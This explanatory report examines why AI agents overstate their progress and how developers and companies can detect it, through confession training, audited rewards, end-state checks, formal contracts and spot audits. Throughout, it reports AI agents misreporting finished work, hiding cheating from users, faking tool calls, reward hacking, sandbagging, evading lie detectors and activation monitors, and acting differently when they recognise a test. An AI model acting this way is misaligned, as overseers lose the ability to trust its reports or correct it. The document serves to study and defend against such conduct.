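Agents may overstate their progress because they imitate the text they were trained on. People usually summarize their work once it is done, so a model trained on human text could learn to associate such summaries with success. Many models also learn from answers written by an earlier model, called the teacher. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) traced two of Gemini's unwanted traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to its teacher. For some sets of prompts, the traits disappeared when a different teacher wrote the answers, but not when the prompts were left out. Engels and Nanda did not study overstated reports, but a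 teacher could pass on that habit in the same way.

Imitation and reward can also work together. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to predict how common a behaviour will become from how common it is after imitation and how much the reward favours it. A behaviour becomes more common if it raises the reward, becomes less common if it lowers the reward, and stays about as common if it makes no difference. The researchers used measurements made before reinforcement learning to predict whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common under different reward functions. An agent might therefore pick up a habit of confident summaries from human text and keep it because no grader discourages it. Imitation before reinforcement learning can't by itself explain why o3 became more sensitive to the grader during the run.

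The agent may instead have lost the relevant information. This is quite likely in a migration with many compactions, but it can't explain most of the misleading reports in OverclaimBench, where the material fit in every proprietary model's context window. It doesn't explain Sol's notes either, since a model can't leave instructions for its later contexts to hide a mistake it has forgotten.

Finally, agents may not reliably know what they did. In OverclaimBench's proof review, agents that approved a faulty proof also stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty step visibly had none. Smyth and colleagues suggest that these models recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it from memory instead of checking the text. Such an agent could sincerely report a check that it never made. When models had wrongly reported completion, Wang and colleagues asked them to report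 the stage again. The models always repeated their answer, which is consistent with this explanation but also with repeating a lie.

Other evidence suggests that agents sometimes don't fully report problems they have identified, which weak self-knowledge can't explain. According to the news site Forkast, the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol often played down or left out cheating in its summaries for users while calling it cheating in its own reasoning.

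Each explanation suggests a different experiment:

| Explanation | Experiment | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for apparent success | Train copies of one model with graders that check claims more or less thoroughly | More thorough checks lead to fewer overclaims |
| Imitation | Count overclaims before reinforcement learning, then repeat the training with more candid summaries as examples | Overclaims are common from the start and become rarer with candid examples |
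| Lost context | Give the agent an accurate record of its work just before it reports | Most overclaims disappear |
| Weak self-knowledge | Compare the false report with the agent's reasoning while it worked | The same mistake appears in the reasoning |

Only a developer can run the two training experiments, but the company can try the lost-context experiment with little more effort than requesting another report. It can have a program list the modules whose files have not changed since the migration began, give the agent the list, and ask for a new count. If the agent lowers its figure from 240, missing information was probably at least part of the problem. If it still reports 240 even though some of the modules it counted are on the list, the company can rule out the simplest form of lost context and should expect better record-keeping alone to do little to improve the agent's reports.

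## Training agents to report their own failures

A developer that wants more honest reports can change what training rewards. It can have the agent write a separate account of its failures and reward that account only for honesty. OpenAI tested this method in December 2025 and calls the accounts confessions. The developer can also check some of the work that the grader accepted and correct the training for any errors. Researchers at Purdue University and the National University of Singapore tested this second method in September 2026, on a far smaller model than OpenAI's.

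### How a confession works

The procedure in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) has five steps:

1. The model answers the user, and the usual graders score the answer for correctness, helpfulness, style, safety and so on.
2. A system message, which is an instruction from the developer and not the user, asks for a confession about that answer.
3. The model lists every explicit or implicit instruction that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything ambiguous or hard to judge.
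4. A separate grader scores the confession for completeness and accuracy.
5. Training uses this score only to change how the model confesses. The reward for the main answer stays the same whatever the model admits.

If the company's agent had learned to confess, it could report 240 finished modules and then list the ones it never tested. During training, such a confession would not have lowered its reward, whereas admitting the same thing in an ordinary report could have.

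### What the tests found

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way, then tested it on tasks that differed from its training and were designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure includes cases in which the model did nothing wrong, so the share of failures it left unconfessed is higher. If it misbehaved in a fifth of cases, it would have left 22% of its failures unconfessed.

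According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of OpenAI's paper, the model confessed at least half the time when it misbehaved in 11 of 12 evaluations. Five of these tested for hallucination, which means presenting invented information as fact:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The published shares add up to only 95.3%, so any figures derived from them are approximate. The model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations. A principal would have put the chance of a hallucination at 44% before reading a confession, 78% after reading one that admitted a hallucination, and 6% after reading one that admitted none. A confession that admitted none was therefore much stronger evidence than an OverclaimBench report that admitted no gap. But each confession covered a single answer, not hours of work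 by an agent and its subagents.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a model's confessions before and after a newer training run. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, training mainly made it more likely to admit failing an instruction, where earlier it might have said it was unsure. So the model may have become more thorough rather than more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed quite well before the training, and OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions even then.

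### Why honesty could be the easiest way to earn the reward

Barak and colleagues accept that a model could fool the confession grader, but they expect honesty to earn more reward. They imagine a programming problem that the model has a 10% chance of solving and a 50% chance of passing by cheating, so for the main answer the model can expect more reward from cheating. In the confession, a denial might again fool the grader half the time, but the model can also admit what it did and point to the code that cheats, which the grader can easily verify. Honesty earns more reward if the grader accepts such admissions more than half the time.

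More generally, if the grader accepts an honest admission with probability *h* and a false denial with probability *f*, honesty earns the agent more reward on average when *h* > *f*. This approach amounts to raising the reward for admitting failure nearly to 1 in the earlier condition for when a false claim benefits the agent. The agent still has a reason to try hard because it earns the main reward separately.

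OpenAI tested the argument by using the same weak grader for answers and confessions. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to exploit this by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. Its confessions nevertheless became more accurate, until they reported nearly every failure. OpenAI did not repeat this run without confession training, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

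The argument also requires that the model can make an honest account convincing. In the training that *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes, a model could earn reward by claiming without proof that a statement was derivable or that code was correct, whether or not the claim was true. The honest alternative required evidence that a program could check. Models that were better at producing such evidence bluffed less.

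### Failures that the grader would miss

A reader of Barak and colleagues' post objected that some failures are too subtle for this to work. An agent might tamper with a measurement in a way a person would hardly notice, then write in its confession what a person would conclude from the obvious evidence, perhaps that the worst problem is trivial. Verifying that confession would take as much work as checking the original task.

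Suppose the grader detects undisclosed tampering 1% of the time, and misinterprets and rejects an honest explanation 10% of the time. Confessing only to a trivial fault then earns the reward 99% of the time, compared with 90% for full honesty.

Barak and colleagues reply that a model can rarely be sure what the grader will notice, so admitting the problem is safer. They are also exploring graders that use more computing power than the model and a heavy penalty for leaving tampering out of a confession. In this example, the penalty would have to exceed nine times the reward for honesty to be the better strategy. The reply is more convincing for blatant cheating, which graders find more often.

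It may be harder to get a model to report its motives than its actions. In one follow-up test, the model had a reason to answer badly because its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. Its confessions on this test seemed to get worse with training. In most of the apparent failures to confess, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to keep its score down.

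### Failures that the model does not recognise

Rewarding honesty can't make a model report a failure it doesn't know about. Almost all the missed confessions in OpenAI's study came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not realised that it had made a mistake.

*BaitBench* (2026) gives some idea of how often agents know they have taken a shortcut. It plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and two judges agreed that agents had exploited them in 681 runs. In 59.3% of these runs, the agent identified the shortcut or questioned the method's validity in its own text, so it knew enough to report the problem. This includes 42.7% in which it presented the shortcut as a successful strategy. In the other 40.7%, the text doesn't show whether the agent had noticed.

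A model can also recognise cheating in general but not in its own work. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a small coding model that learned to cheat during training. It could still identify the tricks as cheating but described its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating.

Questions about general habits are even less useful. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read an abstract description of a situation and reported how they would behave. Their answers had almost no correlation with how they behaved (0.04) and understated harmful behaviour. The company should therefore ask what the agent did with the last 60 modules, not whether it tends to skip tests.

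Barak and colleagues point out that a confessing model, unlike an outside monitor, has access to the internal computations behind its answer. They have not yet measured how much this helps. It may help little in a long migration, because the agent knows much of the work only from summaries. Barak and colleagues also concede that a model may answer every question in the confession honestly and still not mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

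### Misconduct still pays

Barak and colleagues compare a confession to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in for a reward and keep what it gained from the misconduct. In their programming example, cheating still earns the main reward five times as often as an honest attempt, so training continues to reinforce cheating.

OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal misbehaviour but don't prevent it, and recommends using them for monitoring and diagnosis alongside other safeguards. For example, a developer could use them to find tasks on which cheating works and then fix the graders. The developer can't simply deduct points from the main answer after a confession, because that would reward the model for not confessing. An agent with this training may leave as many modules unfinished as any other, but the company has a better chance of learning which ones.

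### Other self-report methods

Li et al. (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to admit simple factual errors and found that they also became willing to admit hidden objectives. Questioning these models scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect detection, while questioning models without the training scored 0 because they lied. However, the training conversations include deliberate lies for the model to admit, and Chaurasia, Tan and Li, in *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, report that the trained model makes more factual mistakes on similar questions.

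*Split Personality Training* (2026) leaves the main model unchanged and puts the honest reporter in a separate set of weights that stays switched off during ordinary work. *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* describes training agents to call a reporting tool when they behave deceptively. Reporting at the time could suit a long migration better than a confession at the end, when the agent may have lost the details.

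The company can't retrain its agent, but it can ask for a second report. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) suggests that a new format alone won't help much. In 100 runs with a tool call still pending, the agent's answer omitted the problem 73 times. When the agent also had to fill in a structured record, its answer still omitted the problem 70 times. An instruction to be honest cut this to 9, though most of the improved answers contained only a caveat and 8 clearly flagged the problem.

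### Correcting the reward with audits

Confession training does not change the main reward. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) try to correct training when that reward is faulty. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program accepts or rejects each answer.

In their task, the model receives a rule that turns each 1 and each 2 into a pair of digits, and has to apply it to six digits. For example, if 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, then 112212 becomes 121221211221. The checker is deliberately poor and reads only the last two digits of the answer. Every prompt includes a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so a model that copies the hint earns the full reward for a wrong answer.

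Before reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 69.5% of the model's answers, and 30.5% were correct. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, it accepted 99.4%, but only 2.2% were correct.

Let *p* be the share of answers the checker accepts, and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is *p*(1 − *q*), but the reward depends only on *p*. Correctness falls when *q* rises enough to outweigh the gain from a rising *p*. In this experiment, *q* rose from 56.2% to 97.8%.

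One reason *q* can rise is that training reinforces accepted answers in proportion to how often they occur. Moya and colleagues analyse a simple model with one correct answer, one wrong answer that the checker accepts and one that it rejects. Whichever accepted answer is more common becomes even more common relative to the other. In the experiment, wrong but accepted answers started out more common than correct ones, at 39.1% to 30.5%.

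A developer can't reliably detect this from the training record. Moya and colleagues prove it by comparing a case in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some are wrong. The checker gives the same rewards in both, so training produces the same record, and a monitor that sees only the record must reach the same verdict. The developer needs outside information about which answers are correct, which audits can supply. The correction works as follows:

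1. Audit each accepted answer with a fixed probability, such as one in four, to find out whether it is really correct.
2. Weight each error by the inverse of that probability. With one-in-four auditing, each error found counts as four.
3. Use these errors to estimate *e*, the direction of change in the model that would make accepted errors more common. Use the checker's rewards to estimate *g*, the direction that would raise acceptance.
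4. Remove the part of *e* that lies along *g*, leaving *v* = *e* − (*g*·*e* / *g*·*g*) *g*.
5. Subtract a multiple of *v* from the ordinary training update.

Step 4 is meant to keep the correction from slowing the rise in acceptance. Every accepted answer is either right or wrong, so if acceptance holds steady while fewer accepted answers are wrong, more must be right.

With full auditing, 97.2% of test answers were correct. With a quarter of accepted answers audited, 95.2% were correct, and the average number of audits per run fell from 293 to 72. Without step 4, final accuracy was slightly higher, at 98.4% and 96.1%, but the model took longer to improve.

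The experiment was tiny. It used Qwen2-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, and each run trained on only 320 answers, which were strings of ones and twos. The audits were free and always right because a program could compute the correct answer. At the company's price of $15 per check, 72 audits would cost $1,080.

Audits of real work would also be less reliable. If the model can fool the auditor, training will reinforce errors that get past both the checker and the audit. Kinds of errors that nobody audits can also go undetected. Very rare audits make the correction erratic. At a rate of one in 100, for example, each error found counts as 100. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the checker never rejects a correct answer, but real graders sometimes do.

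Moya and colleagues did not train agents to write reports, but a developer could adapt their method by auditing a sample of reports against the work and counting an error each time the grader accepted a false one. Unlike confession training, this would reduce the agent's incentive to make the false claim in the first place.

### A judge of honesty or an audit of outcomes

Confession training requires a grader that accepts honest admissions more readily than false denials. The grader doesn't need access to the correct outcome, so OpenAI could add confessions to all its ordinary training tasks. Audit correction requires the true outcomes for a sample of cases, including some that the checker got wrong.

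Audits would suit most of the migration, because an engineer can check whether a module works for $15. But testing the module might not reveal that the agent had guessed the meaning of an ambiguous requirement, which the agent should disclose in a confession. A developer could combine the methods by auditing some of the confessions to check whether the confession grader rewards honesty.

### Training against a detector

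Deducting points whenever a detector flags a report as false can teach the model to evade the detector instead of becoming honest, as with penalties on written reasoning. Suppose the detector catches 90% of plainly false reports but only 40% of those that come with a plausible excuse. If the model learns to add an excuse every time, alarms fall by more than half while the number of false reports stays the same.

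*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes experiments that used a lie detector when labelling responses for training. Some of the resulting models evaded the detector and gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. Training produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies, or when a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its starting point.

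*The Obfuscation Atlas* reports similar results from a more realistic coding task, in which models could cheat by writing the expected test results into their programs. The detector read the model's internal activations. Some models kept cheating but learned to include a justification that stopped the detector from flagging them. In others, the activations changed until the detector no longer recognised deception, which could happen even without a penalty for being flagged. A strong enough penalty, combined with a limit on how far the model could move from its starting point, could still produce honest models.

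Detectors can penalise honest work as well. In one set of runs in *hacktrace* (2026), a detector based on self-reports deducted an average of 0.6 reward units from honest solutions that passed the tests. Cheating still received the highest reward on problems where no honest solution could pass the visible tests.

Confession training carries some of this risk because the model also learns to satisfy the confession grader. It relies on honest admission being the easiest way to satisfy that grader, and on the main reward giving the model no reason to hide anything. An accurate audit leaves less room for evasion because the agent can pass it only by doing the work correctly.

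The company should ask the developer which detectors it used in training the agent. If the agent learned to satisfy a detector, a clean result from that detector is weak evidence, and the company should give more weight to checks that were not used in training.

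## Checking a report against evidence

The company can compare the agent's report with the work, however the agent was trained. "240 modules done" is too large a claim to check all at once, so the company first has to break it into claims small enough for a single piece of evidence to confirm or contradict.

### From a report to claims

A checkable claim has an action, an object and a result. Before looking at the work, the company should write down what evidence would confirm the claim, so that it doesn't settle for whatever evidence the agent offers.

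Take one line from the agent's report, "module 117 migrated and tests pass", and suppose that module 117 writes customer invoices to a database. The line contains three claims:

| Action | Object | Result | Evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrote the code | Module 117, in the version the company will receive | It builds on the new platform | A fresh build of that version |
| Ran the tests | All 45 tests for module 117, on the same version | All of them pass | The full test output, with skipped tests and the version number |
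| Migrated the module | The invoices it writes | They match those from the old platform | Invoices from both platforms, compared record by record |

The agent only implied the claim about the invoices, but that is the one the company is paying for.

Suppose the test output reads "42 passed, 3 skipped", and the three skipped tests are the ones that connect to the new database. The agent's claim that all 45 tests pass is false, though the agent might defend "tests pass" as accurate because no test failed. The company now knows which three tests to run.

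Yang and colleagues propose questions for checking a report against evidence. For a claim of completion, the reviewer asks which required results the evidence establishes, and under which conditions. For a number or a verdict, the reviewer checks it against the record. For an explanation, the reviewer asks whether the evidence rules out other causes. The reviewer also asks whether the evidence belongs to the right file and version. In one of their cases, an agent pushed a fix and reported that it was "already on that PR" (pull request). But the pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix, so the merged code didn't contain it.

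They recommend that agents attach this information to each claim. For module 117, the agent could write: "Version 3 builds on the new platform. 42 of 45 tests pass. The three database tests have not run." The company should correct a faulty claim and keep the part that is true. Another agent in the study said it had added a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them it had only added supporting code. Withdrawing the whole claim would have hidden six real changes. If an agent loses credit for false claims but not for omissions, it may also learn to leave things out.

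### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The agent ran the tests and 42 passed | Whether the invoices are right, and any effect that no tool result displayed |
| Test results | The module works in the cases tested | Skipped tests, weak tests and untested cases |
| End-state check | The database holds the right invoices and nothing else has changed | Inputs outside the check, and mistakes in the expected answer |
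| Independent rerun | The result doesn't depend on the agent's machine or its account of the run | Anything the original test missed |
| Formal proof | A precisely stated property holds in every case the model covers | Properties nobody stated, and differences between the model and the real system |

The transcript is good evidence of what the agent did but much weaker evidence that the agent's actions worked. The platform has to record the transcript where the agent can't edit it, since agents have faked tool calls in their transcripts, as in the Hugging Face incident. The UK AI Security Institute has found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so transcripts may reveal less about how an agent reached its result.

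Passing tests are convincing only for the conditions they cover. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent added a filter to keep certain saved sessions out of a list, and the recorded tests passed. But when the latest version of the code contained a saved checkpoint, the program returned early without applying the filter. An agent can also make a test pass by weakening it, so the company should run its own copy of the tests.

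In an independent rerun, a program that the agent can't change installs the named version on a clean machine and repeats the tests. This catches a test that passed only because of a leftover file or an edit that the agent never saved to the delivered version. It would not have helped in the case of the 225 passing tests, where the agent had pushed sound code to the wrong place.

### Correct tool calls that leave the database wrong

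Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* opens with a hotel guest who asks a support agent for a quiet room. The agent looks up the booking and replies that it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty. The guest finds out at check-in that the request was never added.

ThinkingBox is a test system that catches such failures by checking the end state. Each attempt starts from a fresh copy of a database with known contents. A second model plays the customer and reveals details such as the booking reference only when the agent asks. After the conversation, a program calculates a hash of the database, a short fingerprint that changes if any record changes, and compares it with the hash of the correct final database. The order of the agent's tool calls doesn't matter, but an unwanted change to another customer's booking fails the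 test. Some requirements leave no trace in the database, such as telling the guest that the hotel can't guarantee the room. For these, a model answers a narrow yes-or-no question about the agent's reply. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) had already compared final databases with a goal state.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, write the verdict on an attempt as a product of *m* checks:

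*V* = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₘ,

where each *c* is 1 if the check passes and 0 if it fails. A single failure makes the whole product zero, so an agent can't make up for a wrong refund with a polite reply.

Eighteen models made 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding in 66.5% of attempts. Many failed attempts ended cleanly after valid actions that changed the database, so a log of successful tool calls would not have revealed the failure. Microsoft sorted the failures of an earlier set of 12 models by their main cause. On average, 77.5% involved a tool error or failed lookup from which the agent never recovered, which a careful reader could find in the transcript. In 12.1%, the tool worked but the agent changed the wrong record, entered a wrong value or broke a policy. An end-state check is most useful for these failures because no error message reveals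 them.

Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 attempts on 47.5% of the tasks. If every attempt had independently had a 66.5% chance of success, it would have done so on about 0.03% of them. Opus 5 must therefore have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others. The agent's failures in the migration may likewise be concentrated in certain kinds of module. If module 117 works, that is some reason to trust the other invoice modules, but little reason to trust the login system.

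An end-state check requires knowing the right answer in advance. This is unusually easy in a migration because the old system can supply the answer. The company can run the old and new versions of module 117 on the same thousand past orders and compare the invoices. It would have to exclude fields that should differ, such as timestamps. The comparison would also count a fault in the old module as correct behaviour. Once written, the check can run on many modules without an engineer looking at each one.

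### Proof before an action runs

All of these checks come after the agent has acted, which is too late if it has deleted the only copy of a database. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose a system that checks each action beforehand. The principal and the agent's provider write a contract in a formal language, with conditions that must hold at every moment and a goal that counts as completion. Each tool call then goes through four steps:

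1. The agent proposes the call and attaches a proof that it keeps the conditions.
2. A program called the Airlock works out for itself what the agent has to prove, using the contract, a formal description of the tool and the information the agent can see.
3. A small proof checker tests the proof.
4. If the proof is correct, the Airlock runs the call. Otherwise nothing runs, and the agent receives the reason and can try again.

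The agent has the harder task of finding the proof, and the Airlock only has to check it. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent arranges a family's trip. It may commit at most €2,000, may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and may send the passport only to the consulate. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel's rating is 5. Later, a malicious email tells it to send the passport to another address. No valid proof exists for either call, so the Airlock blocks both without detecting the conflict of interest or the trick. It also withholds the agency's €300 fee until the records contain bookings for all three nights and a granted visa.

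The guarantee holds even for a malicious agent, but only if the Airlock's software, the proof checker and the descriptions of the tools are sound. The contract also has to capture what the parties want, which Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge is a substantial task. For conditions that no formula can express, such as whether a hotel is good enough, the parties choose a model and a prompt in advance and accept the model's verdict as true. The proof can then establish that the model rated the hotel 8, but not whether that rating is right.

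For the migration, the company could require that the agent never commit more than $8,000, and never delete an old module until the new one has a recorded pass on its end-state check. These rules cap the possible loss, which staged trust requires. Proving that module 117 works is much harder, because someone would first have to define mathematically what a working invoice module does.

### Automated reviewers

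The company could have another model check the agent's claims against the transcript. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to do this, using GPT-6 Astra. It receives a report and the record of the work that came before it, but nothing from afterwards, such as a user's complaint. It picks out the checkable claims and compares each with the record, looking for the kinds of error the team had found in SWE-chat. For each claim, it returns a verdict with the relevant excerpts and its reasons.

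They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports that people had already labelled:

| Reviewer | False or unsupported claims found | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, asked simply to find unfaithful claims | 59.7% | 78.8% |

The same model found far more false claims when it had a method to follow. In one case, an agent had described a list as having "infinite scroll" when the user had to press a "Load more" button, and only FaithDetector detected the error. Some of its false alarms occurred because it was too strict. For example, it rejected a claim that an installation had created a certain file because nobody had looked for the file afterwards, although the tool normally creates it. The scores exclude claims that the human annotators couldn't settle from the record, and a company is likely to encounter some claims like that.

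An alternative is to monitor the model's internal activity. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, do this as follows:

1. At each step of a task, they record the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, from one of its layers.
2. They join the activations from the first step, a weighted average from recent steps, and those from the current step. The first step is there because it represents the original request.
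3. A simple statistical model, trained on labelled runs, turns these numbers into the probability that the agent will claim a success it has not achieved.
4. If the probability passes a threshold, the program interrupts the agent. It asks the agent to check whether its evidence supports its progress, whether a tool failed, and whether it has used a substitute source that it should disclose.
5. The program repeats the check on the final report before delivering it.

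On three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, this detector's AUROC was on average 0.086 higher than the best AI judge's, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The interruptions cut false claims of completion by 40.6% on average.

All the false claims in this experiment came from tasks that the researchers had made impossible, while many of the honest reports came from tasks that went well. A detector could therefore do fairly well by picking up signs that a task was failing, rather than signs of dishonesty. That would still be a useful warning, but it would miss an agent that skips work it could have done. The company also can't use MCAIR on a model it rents over the internet, because it has no access to the activations. The developer would have to run the detector and pass on the result.

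### Why most alarms can be false

METR's investigators used AI to read the agents' transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, many of them millions of tokens long. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) put the investigators' spending at roughly $400,000 and ask how the investigators could know that the AI's findings were true. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, which probably covers Hall and Thompson's study, reports that AI reviewers caught about 98% of reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task). The reviewers also raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so only two in five alarms were right.

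A very good detector can produce mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a company has 10,000 reports, 2% of them false, and its reviewer catches 98% of the false reports but wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. The reviewer catches 196 of the 200 false reports and flags 490 of the 9,800 true ones, so only 196 of the 686 alarms, or 29%, are right.

In general, if a share *b* of reports is false, the reviewer catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then the share of alarms that are right is

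*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The same reviewer looks very different when false reports are common:

| False reports among 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right | False reports missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 196 | 490 | 29% | 4 |
| 10% | 980 | 450 | 69% | 20 |
| 37% | 3,626 | 315 | 92% | 74 |

FaithDetector's 90.9% precision also depends on how common unfaithful claims were in its test. Its published scores imply that about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful and that it wrongly flagged 2.2% of the faithful ones. At the same error rates, if only 2% of claims had been unfaithful, 44% of its alarms would have been right.

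Even the reviewer whose alarms are mostly false saves a lot of work. At $15 per check, following up 686 alarms costs $10,290, compared with $150,000 for checking all 10,000 reports. But people who find that seven in every ten alarms are false may stop taking them seriously. A second reviewer with the same error rates could help. If it made its mistakes independently, about 192 true alarms and 25 false ones would remain after both reviews. Two copies of one model would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second review should use different evidence, such as the result of an end-state check.

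Anyone who follows up an alarm has to look at the work itself. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) describes runs in which a grader accused Claude Fable 5.2 of cheating. The accusations at first looked like grader errors, based on the model's account of its solutions. But the numbers in the code differed slightly from those the model had described, and the difference changed what the solution did.

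The 98% may also not apply to the company's reports. OpenTools notes that reviewers missed some subtle reward hacking and caught sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in only 71% to 81% of cases, all of them synthetic. Even a good reviewer will also miss a broken module if it reads only the transcript and the transcript shows no sign of the fault.

### Tasks that the agent cannot finish

The company can also test the agent's honesty by giving it a task with something missing. Suppose an accountant removes the receipt for an $85 dinner, then asks an agent to match 40 card payments to their receipts and report the total for each category. An honest agent matches 39 payments and reports that the dinner has no receipt. A dishonest or careless one might copy the $85 from the card statement and report that all 40 match, or even create a fake receipt.

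This kind of test is easy to score because the accountant already knows that any report that all 40 receipts match is false. The accountant should also run the task with the missing receipt restored, because otherwise an agent that always complains about missing documents would get a perfect score. Guo and colleagues built their 200 impossible tasks on the same idea, and Xu and colleagues added versions in which every tool worked and the agent could succeed.

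For the migration, the company could add a copy of an old module that depends on a library with no equivalent on the new platform. If the agent reports this module as migrated, the company has caught an overclaim using only one extra module. It should keep the copy out of the delivered system and the count of 400. Passing the test is weaker evidence about the agent's honesty, because an agent may admit that it couldn't do one task and still hide that it skipped another it could have done. Most incomplete reports in OverclaimBench hid skipped work of this kind.

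### When the agent recognises a test

A test of honesty is less informative if the agent behaves differently when it notices the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats this as a question of external validity, or whether results hold outside the test. OpenAI therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployments, and audits that actively look for misbehaviour. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), models can recognise a test from inconsistencies in its data or tool responses. For example, a set of forty real receipts with one removed would look less suspicious than forty invented receipts with the same layout and consecutive numbers.

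In a quick experiment that peralice calls very tentative, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%. A company that tested Fable 5.2 in a way that was obviously a test could therefore greatly underestimate how often it takes forbidden shortcuts.

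Recognising a test can also make an agent look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose moved its score substantially in opposite directions.

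These results are compatible because the sentence that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also revealed what the benchmark measured. The company should worry more about an agent that can guess that the test measures honest reporting than about one that merely suspects a test. It should leave reminders about honesty out of the test unless every module's instructions include them, and it should make the impossible module look like the other 400.

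The company can also compare the agent's behaviour in the test with its behaviour on ordinary work. If the agent admits every planted failure but engineers keep finding unreported faults in modules that nobody tampered with, the company should give the engineers' findings more weight than the test result. To make this comparison, engineers need to check some ordinary modules as well as the suspicious ones.

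## How many reports to audit, and which

A spot audit is a close check of a randomly chosen part of the reported work. The company could use one to estimate how many of the 240 modules are sound, to catch at least one false claim, or to deter the agent from making false claims. Each purpose requires a different number of checks and a different way of choosing the modules.

### Estimating how many modules are sound

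Suppose the company picks ten modules at random from each batch of 60 and checks them at $15 each. Nine pass in the first batch, eight in the second, seven in the third and six in the fourth. That makes 30 out of 40, or 75%, so about 180 of the 240 modules are probably sound. The audit costs $600, a sixth of what a full check would cost.

The true share could easily be higher or lower. A 95% interval contains every share *p* that is reasonably compatible with the result, which here means every *p* for which

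|0.75 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/40).

This gives a range of roughly 60% to 86%, or 144 to 206 modules. By the earned-value formula, the total cost would be about $7,800 with 206 sound modules and about $11,100 with 144. The audit therefore suggests an overrun, but the migration could still finish within its $8,000 budget.

Halving the margin of error normally takes four times as many checks. Here about 107 checks would be enough, because they would cover almost half of the modules, but they would still cost $1,600.

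The fall from nine passes to six might mean that the later modules are harder, or that the agent has become careless. But ten checks per batch are too few to be sure the decline is real. If all four batches were equally good, more than one audit in ten would still show a rise or fall at least this steep. Ten or twenty more checks in the fourth batch would be worth the $150 to $300, since that batch is probably the best guide to later ones.

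Finding no problems in a small sample also doesn't rule out a high failure rate. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports how often agents did damage when they repeated the same business task. When eight runs produced no damage, the 95% interval for the damage rate reached 37%, and after 16 clean runs it reached 21%. One task went wrong in 4 of 32 runs, so a principal who watched only one run would have had a seven-in-eight chance of seeing no problem.

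### Catching at least one false claim

Sometimes the company only needs to know whether it can take the agent's word at all, and a single false claim would settle that. Let *f* be the share of claims that are false, and *s* the chance that a check reveals a false claim when it meets one. Each audit then exposes a false claim with probability *fs*, and *n* independent audits all miss with probability (1 − *fs*)ⁿ. To bring this down to a chosen miss chance *η*, the company needs

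*n* = ln *η* / ln(1 − *fs*),

rounded up. With 10% false claims and perfect checks, 29 audits give a 95% chance of catching at least one. Weaker checks raise the number quickly:

| False claims | Every check succeeds | Half succeed | 1% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | 23 | 1,197 |
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 2,995 |
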